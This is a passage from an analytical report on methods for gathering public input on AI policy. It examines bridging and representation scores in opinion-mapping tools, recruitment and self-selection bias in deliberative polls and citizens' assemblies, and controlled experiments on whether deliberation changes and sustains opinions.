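The constant m is the same for everyone, iᵤ reflects how generously the user rates overall, and iₙ reflects how well the note does in general. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the algorithm learns from the votes. When a note's supporters all come from one end of that scale, the last term explains their votes and iₙ stays low. A high iₙ means people liked the note more than their viewpoints would predict. The peacebuilding process looked for statements with a high iₙ and penalised those with a strong slant in either direction.

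This method does not need preset groups, but Revel and Pénigaud cautiously report that its fitting procedure seems to produce a polarised set of viewpoints even when the votes are not polarised.

### Product, minimum or many splits

Multiplying the groups' rates of support and taking the lowest rate define a bridging statement differently. Blair and colleagues illustrate this with 100 people, 70 in one group and 30 in the other, and a statement that 60 of them support. The minimum is highest when support is proportional to group size, with 42 supporters in the large group and 18 in the small one, or 60% of each. The product is highest when 30 supporters come from each group, which is 43% of the large group and all of the small one. The product is then 0.43, compared with 0.36 for the proportional split. Polis's formula, which multiplies the rates, would therefore rank a statement that most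 of the larger group does not support above one that 60% of each group supports.

The difference between the minimum and the product may seldom matter in practice, since *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports that the two track each other closely. In four Polis datasets, the paper also found no significant association between a statement's ambiguity and its minimum support across groups, and the correlations were close to zero or negative. This is some evidence against the suspicion that vague statements win on Polis, though it may not carry over to broad principles of AI conduct.

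Blair and colleagues make the more basic objection that both platforms rely on a single division of the participants. They propose using every statement as a dividing line. To score a statement about warnings on chatbots, for example, they would look at its support among people who approve of romantic chatbots and among people who do not, then repeat this with participants divided by each of the other statements in the conversation, and average the results. One version, which they call pairwise disagreement, takes every pair of people who support the statement, measures how often the two disagree on everything else, and adds up the results.

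The team tested its measures on data from Polis and on approval votes from the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, with more than 2,500 voters each. When votes were missing, the new rankings were significantly more stable than Polis's. That result would be expected if relying on a single set of groups makes Polis's rankings less stable, but the evidence comes from the people who designed the alternative.

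They also prove a guarantee for incomplete votes. Let m be the number of statements, ε the largest acceptable error in a score and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Let γ be the smaller of two numbers: the lowest probability that a participant votes on any given statement, and the smallest share of participants on either side of one. The number of participants that is certain to suffice for pairwise disagreement is then

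n = 9000 × ln(m/δ) / (ε²γ³)

In this formula, n grows only with the logarithm of m, so doubling the number of statements requires few extra participants. But with 100 statements, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.2, n is about 855 million. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that such worst-case figures may be unattainable and point to their experiments, where far fewer people were enough. The proof also assumes that the chance of a vote depends on the statement and not on the voter, which isn't true when early participants miss statements written later.

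### Choosing a list of statements

Organisers usually publish a list of statements, and the highest-scoring ones may all express the same popular idea. Halpern and colleagues studied how to choose such lists in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2023). According to Hafid and colleagues, Halpern's group observed that picking a subset of opinions from agree and disagree votes is equivalent to electing a committee by approval voting, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like. Voting theorists have worked out conditions under which a committee does not leave out a large minority, and the same conditions can therefore be applied to a list of statements drawn from Polis or Remesh.

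Researchers in this setting have most often used a condition called justified representation. Suppose an organiser has n participants and wants to publish a list of k statements. The list satisfies justified representation if every group of at least n/k participants who all approve of some statement in common includes at least one member who approves of at least one statement on the list. With 100 participants and a list of five, any 20 people who all approve of the same statement must include at least one who approves of a statement on the list.

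The protection is fairly weak because only one of the 20 has to approve of a statement on the list, and that statement need not be the view they share. If everybody approves of "AI should be safe", any list containing that statement satisfies the condition, whatever the other four are. Hafid and colleagues cite earlier work in which one or two statements were typically enough to satisfy the condition for a list of eight, so the other six or seven could be anything. A stricter version, balanced justified representation, assigns each participant to one of the selected statements and requires each statement to have roughly the same number of participants.

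Hafid and colleagues compared these rules with others on Remesh data from samples of the US public. The data covered six questions about protests, with 105 to 307 participants each. They called two of the questions controversial because a random list of five answers left more than 20% of participants without any answer they approved of, compared with fewer than 5% on the other four. The table shows how the rules performed on the controversial questions. "Unrepresented" means that a participant approves of nothing on the list.

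| Rule | How it chooses answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Most approvals overall | No better than random selection at reducing the number of unrepresented people, and sometimes worse |
| Bridging | Highest minimum approval across five political groups | Better than engagement, but usually behind the representation rules |
| Diversity | Covers the range of answers as fully as possible | Best coverage of that range, and fewer unrepresented people than the two representation rules at some moderate list lengths |
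| Justified representation, plain or balanced | Looks for answers with the most support among people not yet represented | Large early reductions in the number of unrepresented people |
| DiverseBJR, the authors' own rule | Balanced justified representation that tries to avoid similar answers | Largest reductions with lists of two or three |

The poor result for engagement makes sense because the most popular answers often appeal to the same people, so adding another one does little for everyone else. Bridging did best on the measure of cross-group consensus, which it is designed to maximise.

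These results are a good reason not to treat a list of bridging statements as a summary of what participants think, but they are weaker evidence for the exact ranking of the rules. The votes were mostly Remesh's predictions, which Hafid and colleagues converted into approvals when the estimated probability exceeded 50%. The main patterns held when they repeated the comparison on real votes from a British study with 174 groups of five people. However, that dataset did not include political leanings, so they could not test bridging on it. Bridging's place in the ranking is therefore based on predicted votes about a single topic.

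### What a high score is evidence of

All of these calculations use votes, and some of Remesh's also use the text of the answers, but none uses information about how a participant arrived at a vote. A +1 has the same effect on the score whether the participant spent a weekend reading about companion chatbots or tapped through the statements on a bus.

A high group-informed consensus score based on many votes is therefore good evidence that the people in each group who voted on a statement tended to agree with its wording. Small changes in wording can matter a lot. In the Uber conversation, the anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but did not dispute that taxi services could improve.

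The score may also partly reflect what participants saw of other people's votes, because Polis can show them the opinion map while they vote. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* says that observers have reasonably asked whether Polis is meant to survey a population or develop consensus, and that showing the map makes the question more pressing. When Small and colleagues wrote in 2021, no study had measured how seeing the map affects participants' behaviour.

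The formulas would work equally well on better-informed votes, so none of this is a defect in them. Members of a citizens' assembly, for example, could vote on one another's statements in Polis on their last day, after hearing and debating the evidence. The software would do the same calculation, and the result could be called considered judgment because of the deliberation before the vote.

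## Who takes part in each method

A result can represent the public only if the participants do, because neither discussion nor an algorithm can add the views of people who never joined. People drop out at every stage of recruitment, and those who stay tend to differ from those who leave.

### From invitation to volunteering

Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually invite thousands of randomly chosen people, then select the members from those who volunteer. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual response rate at 2 to 5%. Some groups, such as college graduates, accept more often than others, so the volunteers tend to be far from representative.

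A deliberative poll in Finland in November 2023, on drug policy and fuel taxes, had a better response. *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista* (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' report in Finnish, describes the recruitment. The organisers invited 30,000 people and sent a reminder eleven days later, and 2,333 (7.8%) volunteered. They divided the volunteers by sex, age, education, language and electoral district, and drew names at random within each group. They wanted 600 participants but invited more to allow for cancellations. 671 people took part, and each received €200.

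| Trait | Participants | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| Aged 18–34 | 39.0% | 24.2% |
| Aged 65–80 | 16.8% | 28.5% |
| Swedish speakers | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| Basic education only | 18.3% | 18.8% |
| Higher education | 33.1% | 26.7% |

Grönlund and colleagues call the youngest group slightly overrepresented, but 15 percentage points is a large gap, and it affected the results. Before the discussions, average support for a trial of supervised drug-use rooms, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 6.3 in the youngest group and 3.7 in the oldest. The published averages for all participants are 5.5 before and 6.2 after. Weighting the age groups to match the population changes these to about 5.1 and 6.0, so the published figures overstate initial support and slightly understate the increase.

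### Selecting the members

Organisers set quotas to correct the imbalance among volunteers. For example, a panel of 40 might need 19 to 21 women, with similar limits for age, education and other traits relevant to the topic.

Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection. If eight graduates and two non-graduates volunteer for a panel of four that must have two of each, the organisers have to take both non-graduates, while each graduate has a 25% chance. With six or seven traits to balance, finding any panel that meets all the quotas becomes difficult. Older algorithms added one person at a time, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. They usually found a valid panel but did not control anyone's chance of being on it.

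Flanigan and colleagues tested a widely used algorithm of this kind, called LEGACY, on data from ten real panels. In nine of them, it gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. One panel had 825 volunteers for 75 places, an average chance of 9.1%, but the unluckiest volunteer had a chance of at most 0.03%. The people least likely to be selected tended to have many traits that were overrepresented among the volunteers. In the median case, they were more than 100 times less likely to be selected than the average volunteer. Such people volunteer more often, but not by enough to offset this, because the usual rate of volunteering is 2 to 5% and 100 times that would exceed 100%.

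The team's own algorithm, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. It works in four steps:

1. Start with a few panels that meet the quotas.
2. Assign each panel a probability so that the volunteers' chances are as fair as possible.
3. Search for another valid panel that would make the chances fairer, add it and recalculate.
4. When no further panel would help, draw one panel at random using the final probabilities.

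The algorithm does not have to list every possible panel, because there is always a fairest set of probabilities that gives only a small number of panels any chance of being chosen. For the panel with 825 volunteers, LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer to 2.4%. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels.

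Volunteers can also check the draw. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped the organisers convert the probabilities into a list of 1,000 numbered panels, some of them duplicates. Lottery machines then picked the three digits of the winning number. A volunteer who appeared on 47 of the panels could see that her chance was 4.7%. Flanigan et al. (2021) later proved how fair such lotteries can be in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*.

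All of this makes selection fairer to people who volunteered. It has no effect on the 95% or more who usually do not reply.

### Why a balanced sample can still be skewed

Suppose organisers invite 10,000 people to an assembly on chatbots. Half are men and half women, and half of each sex are under 50, which makes four groups of 2,500. In every group, 30% are keen on technology. Of these keen people, 8% accept the invitation, compared with 2% of everyone else.

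| In each group of 2,500 | Invited | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Keen on technology | 750 | 60 |
| Not keen | 1,750 | 35 |
| Total | 2,500 | 95 |

The overall response rate is 3.8%, which is normal. The organisers now draw 25 people at random from each group. Their panel of 100 matches the population exactly on age and sex, and every volunteer had the same chance of selection, so LEXIMIN could not improve on the draw. But about 63 of the 100 members will be keen on technology, compared with 30% of the population.

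Whether this matters depends on the question. Suppose 70% of people who are keen to take part and 40% of the rest want to allow romantic chatbots. Support would then be 49% in the population and about 59% on the panel before deliberation began. Support on the panel would still be about 59% if organizers invited ten times as many people and chose a panel of 1,000.

The organisers could ask volunteers how interested they are in technology and add a quota for it. The pool contains 140 people who are not keen, and they need only 70. But only 2% of people who are not keen agreed to spend days discussing a subject that doesn't interest them, and those who did may be unusually sociable, dutiful or short of money. Organisers can set quotas for traits they measure, but quotas can't add unwilling people to the sample, because everyone in the pool has agreed to take part.

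### Attendance and the final survey

Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots recruited from YouGov's opt-in panels, so everyone it approached had already signed up to answer surveys. Chang and colleagues give the numbers at each stage:

| Stage | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the first survey | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Were interested in the forum | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
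| Received an invitation | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part and finished | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Joined the control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
| Finished as controls | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |

*Understanding Participation in Deliberative Polling*, a conference abstract on the forum by Ciesla, one of the report's contributors, gives only the final totals, which leave out everyone lost at earlier stages. Two-thirds of those surveyed had no interest in the forum, and about 61% of those invited did not complete it. The final participants were 9.4% of the people YouGov had surveyed. This rate is not comparable to the 2 to 5% for invitations to assemblies, because the forum's count begins with people who had already joined a survey panel and answered a questionnaire.

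Chang and colleagues say that the results are generalisable to each country's population because YouGov weighted them by age, sex and education, and in the United States also by race. Weighting can correct a shortage of older women, for example, but only if the older women who took part think like those who did not. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, which seems high for eleven months after ChatGPT's release, and the weights would not correct that. It may not have distorted the results much, since users and non-users generally held similar views.

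Before the event, the organisers compared participants' attitudes with those of controls. They tested 36 proposals at the 5% level, so chance alone would be expected to produce about two significant differences per country. They found three in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States, but 13 in Germany, which is too many to attribute to chance. The largest German difference was on letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots, which controls rated 4.8 out of 10 and participants 3.8. Chang and colleagues consider the differences small in substance.

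One possible reason is that different kinds of people dropped out of the two groups. About 74% of controls finished, compared with 39% of the people invited to the forum, which is understandable because controls only had to fill in another survey, while the forum took a weekend. The controls had also said they were interested in the forum, so even a perfect match would not have shown whether participants resembled uninterested people. A stronger check would compare the participants with the 10,868 first-survey respondents who were not interested.

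The figures for a national deliberative poll on AI in India are harder to interpret. *Deliberating AI in India*, a conference abstract by Serban, reports that 1,068 people answered the baseline survey, 570 were in the treatment and control groups, and 271 "completed the post-survey after deliberation". The 271 are 48% of the 570, but this is not an attendance rate because the 570 include controls, who were not asked to deliberate.

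If all 271 were deliberators, the completion rate depends on how many of the 570 were in the treatment group. With the same split as in Meta's 2023 forum, the treatment group would have had about 414 people, 65% of whom finished. If the 271 include controls, fewer of them deliberated and the rate was lower. In either case, at most 271 people, a quarter of the baseline sample, both deliberated and answered the final survey. It would also help to know their ages, since Serban found that opinions differed by age.

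### Open links

In opinion mapping, the organiser often publishes a link, and anyone who sees it can join. Sitra, a Finnish public innovation fund, used Polis this way for a consultation on Finland's future, and 18,000 people took part. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026), a German foundation, dates the consultation to 2024, but according to Sitra's *What do you think, Finland?* it began on 15 September 2023 and lasted four weeks.

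Anyone living in Finland could vote without logging in. Sitra's *FAQ* (2023) explains that the only personal data collected was the IP address, which the software used to recognise people returning on the same device. Somebody who voted on a phone and again on a laptop could therefore count as two participants. A response rate cannot be calculated, because no one knows how many people saw the link and ignored it.

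In September 2025, Sitra and the consultancy Reaktor held a similar consultation on AI in public services. They advertised it online, at events and by email, and Reaktor's *Finns want AI in public services to be transparent, European and human-led* reports that 10,000 randomly selected Finns were also invited by post. Postal invitations can reach people who would never come across the link otherwise. But the participants as a whole were not a random sample, because letter recipients joined the same conversation as everyone else. Giving the recipients their own link would have let the organisers compare the two groups.

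Sitra's *Summary* says the aim was to involve a broad range of people, not to represent the population perfectly. A relatively high share of participants had higher education, and most lived in cities. The *Summary* still describes what "Finns" think about AI, which is a broader claim than this recruitment can support.

Experience with AI was the only background factor that clearly separated the two opinion groups. In the group positive about AI, 27% said they rarely or never used it, compared with 66% in the cautious group. Advertising that attracted more regular users would probably have changed the balance between the groups.

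### Unequal votes, early departure and campaigns

The AI consultation had 6,429 participants, who cast 352,929 votes on 194 statements. They averaged 55 votes each, but participation varied widely. More than 1,000 people voted once, and only about half voted more than 20 times. Including those who voted once, 27.4% of participants cast fewer than the seven votes needed to join an opinion group. The more active half of participants must therefore have cast roughly 90% of the votes or more.

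The percentages for each statement therefore describe whoever stayed long enough to see it. The most popular statement, that under-18s should also learn to search for information without AI, had 97% agreement among its 2,109 voters, who were about a third of all participants. Early departures also affect the size of the opinion groups. The cautious group made up 81% of the people the software could group but 59% of everyone who took part. Sitra warns that the uneven voting may have skewed the data. It also left about fifteen late statements out of the analysis because they received too few votes.

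People who leave an online opinion mapping exercise after one vote may be bored or busy, or may dislike the first statement they see. Those who stay probably care more about the subject. Dropout can skew deliberative polls too, but an organiser who surveyed people beforehand can compare those who left with those who stayed. A single anonymous vote gives an organiser almost no information for that comparison.

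Open links also make organised participation easy. Suppose a statement has 2,000 votes, half in favour, and an association persuades 300 members to vote for it. Agreement rises from 50% to 57%. The new percentage partly measures how well the association is organised, although the members may be sincere and mobilising them is ordinary politics.

Fake participation is a more serious threat. OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* lists astroturfing, or fake grassroots support, among the problems that moderation tools are meant to prevent, and gives AI-generated contributions as an example. In 2023, Sitra relied partly on moderators who checked every statement before publication. These checks can stop a flood of fake statements, but they don't stop a campaign that only casts fake votes.

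### Paid panels with quotas

Organisers can avoid several of these problems by running the same software with a paid panel. A survey company invites people who have signed up to answer questionnaires for money and fills quotas for traits such as age, sex and region. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited this way when they used Polis for Collective Constitutional AI.

An association can't send its members to a closed session, and the organiser can make payment depend on finishing, so votes are spread more evenly. Payment also attracts people without strong feelings about the topic, whom an open link tends to miss. Panel members have still selected themselves, but at an earlier stage and for different reasons. Someone too busy or too suspicious to join a survey panel will not be in the sample, whatever quotas the organiser sets.

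Deliberation can also rely on an opt-in panel, as Meta's forum did, and random invitations can bring people to an online vote, as the Finnish letters did. The method therefore doesn't determine whether participants are representative or self-selected, so each project's recruitment has to be checked separately.

### Sampling error and self-selection error

A random sample differs from the population by chance, and this sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. For a percentage p from n people, expressed as a fraction, the usual 95% margin of error is

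margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Self-selection error arises when willingness to take part is related to opinion, and it does not shrink with size. If supporters of a proposal are r times as likely to take part as opponents, and a fraction s of the population supports it, the expected support in the sample is

rs / (rs + 1 − s)

The number of participants doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose that half the population supports a proposal:

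| Sample | Expected support | Margin of sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 random people who all take part | 50% | ±4.9 points |
| 400 recruited people, supporters 1.1 times as likely to take part | 52.4% | ±4.9 points |
| 18,000 people through an open link, supporters 1.5 times as likely to take part | 60% | ±0.7 points |

The open sample looks the most precise but is the least accurate. Its 10-point error is about typical of a random sample of 25 people. Recruiting another 18,000 participants in the same way would make the result look more certain without correcting the error.

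The 1.1 and 1.5 are assumptions, and the advantage could go the other way. A deliberative event might filter people more severely, because a weekend of discussion demands more time and confidence than clicking a link. Recruited samples have a better chance of keeping the error small, because the organisers decide whom to approach, pay people who would not come for the topic alone and adjust for the traits they have measured. But with response rates of a few per cent, the organisers have to show that these steps worked, preferably by comparing the opinions of participants and non-participants before the event.

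Small samples also provide little information about small minorities. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a sample of 400 will include about 20 of its members, and any percentage for them has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. An open consultation with 18,000 participants might include several hundred. The organisers could not use it to estimate how common a view is within the minority, but they would be much more likely to learn of an objection that nobody in the smaller sample would have thought of.

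## Controlled experiments on whether deliberation changes judgments

People's answers to surveys change for reasons other than deliberation. Even with a sample that resembles the public, organisers therefore have to show that deliberation produced the final answers before they can present them as what the public would think after deliberating.

### What a control group adds

A first survey can start people thinking about a subject they had ignored, and the news can change everyone's views at once. Answers also vary by chance, so someone who gave a proposal 10 out of 10 in a hurry will probably give it a lower score next time, even if her view is the same. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it makes extreme opinions appear to soften.

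Drop-out can change measured support even if nobody changes their mind. If 100 of 200 people support a proposal and 40 opponents go home early, support rises from 50% to 62.5%. Organisers can avoid this error by comparing only people who answered both surveys, but those who stayed may have been the most open to persuasion.

A control group, which answers both surveys but does not attend, lets researchers allow for these influences. They subtract its change from the participants' change, a calculation called difference-in-differences:

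effect = (P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

P stands for the participants' result and C for the control group's, before (1) and after (2) the event. Suppose that organisers ask whether chatbots should have to remind users that they are machines, and that a scandal about a companion chatbot breaks between the two surveys:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40% | 55% | +15 |
| Control group | 42% | 48% | +6 |
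| Estimated effect of the event | | | +9 |

A before-and-after comparison would count all 15 points as the event's effect. The calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, though they can start at different levels. This assumption is safest when organisers assign people to the groups at random and few drop out afterwards. It was less safe in Meta's 2023 forum, where controls were much more likely to finish than people invited to the event.

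### The first deliberative poll

The early evidence had no control group. In April 1994, 301 people spent a weekend in Manchester discussing crime. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) reports that average answers changed significantly on 35 of 52 questions, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19 on a five-point scale, and support for defendants' rights mostly grew.

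Average support for the death penalty hardly changed (3.80 before, 3.79 after), but only 58% of participants gave the same answer both times. Luskin and colleagues count these individual changes as a sign that deliberation works. Some of the change must be noise, though, because people often answer the same question differently the second time even without deliberating. Without a control group, it is impossible to tell how much.

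They argue that nothing obvious in the media could explain the changes. They also cite a 1996 deliberative poll in the United States that had two comparison groups, where most of the significant changes held up against those groups. Eight regional polls for American electric utilities are more interesting. They used almost identical questionnaires but different samples and only partly the same experts, and the results were broadly similar everywhere. This comes fairly close to repeating the process with separate samples. It is weaker evidence about the briefing, because any slant common to all eight events would have produced the same results each time.

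### America in One Room

The best-known controlled experiment took place in Dallas in September 2019, shortly before the American presidential primaries. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters, 523 of whom completed the event. A control group of 844 came from the same nationally representative panel. Participants spent a long weekend discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, in moderated groups of about 13 and in sessions with experts. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the event.

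The team classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On these, at least 15% of each party had chosen the extreme score on its own side, and most party members with a view were on the same side as their extremes. The table gives average ratings for six of them:

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue protecting immigrants brought to the US as children (DACA) | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 | 4.1 → 3.1 |
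| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 | 4.7 → 2.9 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 | 5.1 → 3.8 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 | 2.9 → 2.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

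Compared with the control group, which barely changed, the parties moved significantly closer or ended up on the same side on 20 of the 26 proposals. The gap usually narrowed because both parties moved in the same direction and one moved further, as happened on all six proposals in the table. Part of the narrowing also comes from the limits of the scale, since Democrats already rated DACA at 8.7 and had little room to go higher.

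Among people who started at 0 or 10, the two sides converged on all 26 proposals. This alone is weak evidence that deliberation changed their views, because someone at the end of a scale can only stay put or move inwards. The comparison with controls is stronger evidence, since regression to the mean should affect controls too, and participants moved significantly more than controls on every proposal. Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, an article presenting the organisers' findings, loosely applies the 26 out of 26 figure to participants in general.

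Participants also rated the two parties on a "feeling thermometer", where a higher number means warmer feelings. These are their ratings of the opposing party:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who took part | 19.5 | 32.6 | +13.1 |
| Democrats in the control group | 21.8 | 21.1 | −0.7 |
| Republicans who took part | 20.2 | 34.6 | +14.5 |
| Republicans in the control group | 19.5 | 19.1 | −0.4 |

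The estimated effects are large, about 13.8 points for Democrats and 14.9 for Republicans, and neither the news nor repeated questioning can easily explain them. But the control group stayed at home, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending four days eating and socializing with strangers from the other party. The team expected friendly contact to warm people's feelings regardless of what they concluded about policy.

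### Reading the briefing or discussing it

Participants in a deliberative poll receive a briefing, talk about the subject at home, discuss it in groups and question experts, and any of these steps might change their minds. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues separated the effects of some of these steps in a 2002 deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut, and published the results in 2010 as *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*.

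The poll covered two local issues. One was whether to expand the airport, and the other was whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. The organisers sent all participants a briefing on both. They then randomly assigned 16 small groups, with 132 people in all, to discuss one issue or the other first, and surveyed everyone before switching. At that point, both halves had received the same briefing and had the same chance to talk at home, so any difference between them should come from the session they had just attended. The figures show how far each half had moved since the first interview, on scales from −1 to 1:

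| Opinion | Groups that had just discussed it | Groups that had discussed the other issue |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary or state-encouraged revenue sharing, against local control | +0.313 | −0.012 |
| Expanding airport service, against ending it | −0.168 | −0.085 |

(One sentence in the manuscript attaches the first two figures to the opposite groups, but the discussion around it makes the intended reading clear.)

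On revenue sharing, the briefing and conversations at home barely changed opinions, and the session accounted for nearly all of the shift. When the other half discussed the issue that afternoon and again the next morning, its opinion moved by 0.318. On the airport, people who had not yet discussed it had moved half as far as those who had. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect of the session. Farrar and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about the airport, which the main local newspaper had covered in 74 articles in a year, compared with seven on revenue sharing.

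Fishkin and colleagues cite this study, along with one by Sandefur and colleagues from 2020, for the claim that people who only received information showed "little or no opinion change". The revenue-sharing result supports this claim, but the airport result fits it poorly, because most of the smaller change on the airport seems to have come before the weekend. The New Haven experiment also did not isolate the effect of discussion, because each session included questions to a panel of experts. The groups that began with revenue sharing improved by 40 percentage points on factual questions about it. They may have changed their minds because of what the experts told them, and a good lecture might have had the same effect.

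Researchers could separate the effect of information from the effect of discussion by randomly assigning people to three groups: one that gets nothing, one that gets the briefing and expert sessions, and one that gets those plus the small-group discussion. If support for a proposal rose by 10 points in the second group and 12 in the third, discussion would have added only 2 points.

A result like that would weaken the case for paying for deliberative weekends. Organisers could send the same material to a much larger sample and survey those people afterwards, or show it to people on Polis before they vote. But relying on the material alone would give more power to whoever writes it. In a group discussion, a participant who has experienced the problem can point out what the briefing left out, while someone reading alone may not know enough to notice. Discussion could therefore be worth keeping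 as a check on the briefing even if it changed few opinions.

### Conformity, polarisation and domination

If discussion changes minds, it may do so for bad reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to make groups more extreme in the direction their members already leaned, which he calls the law of group polarisation. He says this happens because members of a group that leans one way hear more arguments for that side, and because they compare themselves with the others and adjust their views to fit in. When researchers had liberals talk only with liberals and conservatives only with conservatives, both kinds of group became more extreme.

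Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll is designed to counter both causes. Random assignment mixes the groups, moderators work through the arguments on each side, nobody votes by show of hands, and the final questionnaire is confidential. Confidentiality alone can't be enough, since the like-minded groups became more extreme even in anonymous answers, so the protection has to come mainly from the mix of people and the balance of arguments.

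The results from Dallas do not settle the matter, because Fishkin and colleagues measured polarisation as the distance between the parties, whereas Sunstein's law is about a group moving further the way it already leaned. On DACA, the parties drew closer, but average support among the 178 Democrats and 120 Republicans combined also rose from about 7.1 to 8.0, as the law predicts. Their average support for the $15 minimum wage fell from about 6.3 to 4.8, against the initial lean. These averages leave out independents and combine all the small groups, so they are only a rough check, but they suggest that the law does not explain the results in general.

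A proper test for polarisation or conformity has to follow each small group. Luskin and colleagues did this for the 20 groups in Manchester, using five combined measures of opinion about crime, giving 100 cases. Polarisation would, in most cases, move a group further from the centre in the direction it already leaned, while conformity would shrink the spread of opinion within each group.

| Test | Share of the 100 cases |
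|---|---|
| Group moved further from the middle of the scale | 46% |
| Group moved further from the average of all participants | 51% |
| Spread of opinion within the group shrank | 53% |

These figures are close to what coin tosses would produce, but the overall percentage hides big differences between subjects. All 20 groups moved further from the middle of the scale on the social causes of crime, such as poor discipline in schools, and none did on police powers. When every group moves the same way, the cause is more likely to be something they shared, such as the briefing or the experts, than the dynamics of particular groups. This gives less reason to worry about conformity, but makes it more important that the shared material is balanced.

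The coin-toss comparison also slightly favours the deliberative poll. A group that looked unusually extreme in the first survey partly because of noisy answers should move back towards the average in the second, so without any group influence the share moving away from the overall average would probably be a little under half. Luskin and colleagues did find some influence on individuals. Someone whose group began with the highest average on a measure would end up, on average, about 4% of the scale higher than someone whose group began with the lowest. They accept that this could be conformity or legitimate persuasion, which the figures can't distinguish. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) later proposed a statistical method for measuring persuasion inside small groups and applied it to a large randomised experiment.

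Domination is a different problem, in which confident or privileged members pull the rest towards their own views. Luskin and colleagues found that education, class, sex and other background traits were weak predictors of how far people's opinions changed. This answers the worry that only the well educated can use a briefing, but it does not rule out domination, because a persuasive minority could move everyone else by the same amount. To test for domination, researchers would have to check whether groups moved towards the positions their more advantaged members held at the start.

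*Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn, examines homogenisation, polarisation and domination together. It treats deliberation as the high end of a continuum that runs from barely deliberative to highly deliberative discussion. It notes that asking a group to make a collective decision may change the effects of discussion. Evidence from deliberative polls therefore doesn't transfer automatically to citizens' assemblies, whose members negotiate a text and vote on it.

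### How long the changes last

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the America in One Room participants and controls again in July 2020, ten months after the event. They combined answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a single score from liberal to conservative. Participants' policy views still differed somewhat from before the event, but most of the shift had faded, and the effect relative to the control group had disappeared.

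Fishkin and colleagues do not think it matters for public consultation that people later went back towards their earlier views. They argue that the purpose is to learn what people think when the issues are fresh and they have engaged with both sides, and that memories naturally fade. This seems right, since a juror's verdict still has value even if she can't explain it a year later. But an organiser can't describe the result as what the public would think if it were better informed without adding that this may hold only for a while. It also remains unclear why people went back. They may have forgotten the arguments, heard better ones, or drifted towards the opinions of their friends and party during a bitter campaign. Only hearing better arguments would count against the views they held in Dallas.

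Other differences lasted longer. In 2020, participants were more likely than controls to say that they were following the campaign and that their political opinions were worth listening to. Shortly before the election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants, compared with 3.8 points among controls.

Most of this gap is unexplained, and it is hard to say how the weekend could have caused so large a difference. A 24-point difference in the lead corresponds to roughly 12 points in Biden's share of the vote. Fishkin and colleagues estimate that the shift in policy views during the weekend raised the probability of intending to vote for Biden by about 2 points across the whole sample, and about 6 among people in or just left of the political centre. Following the campaign and knowing more about politics affected whether people intended to vote, but had no significant effect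 on whether they intended to choose Biden.

The two groups may have differed before the event in some way the surveys missed. To check, the team built a model of voting from the controls' 2019 answers and applied it to the participants. The model predicted most participants' votes well and was wrong mainly for those near the centre. This makes a hidden difference less likely but can't rule one out.

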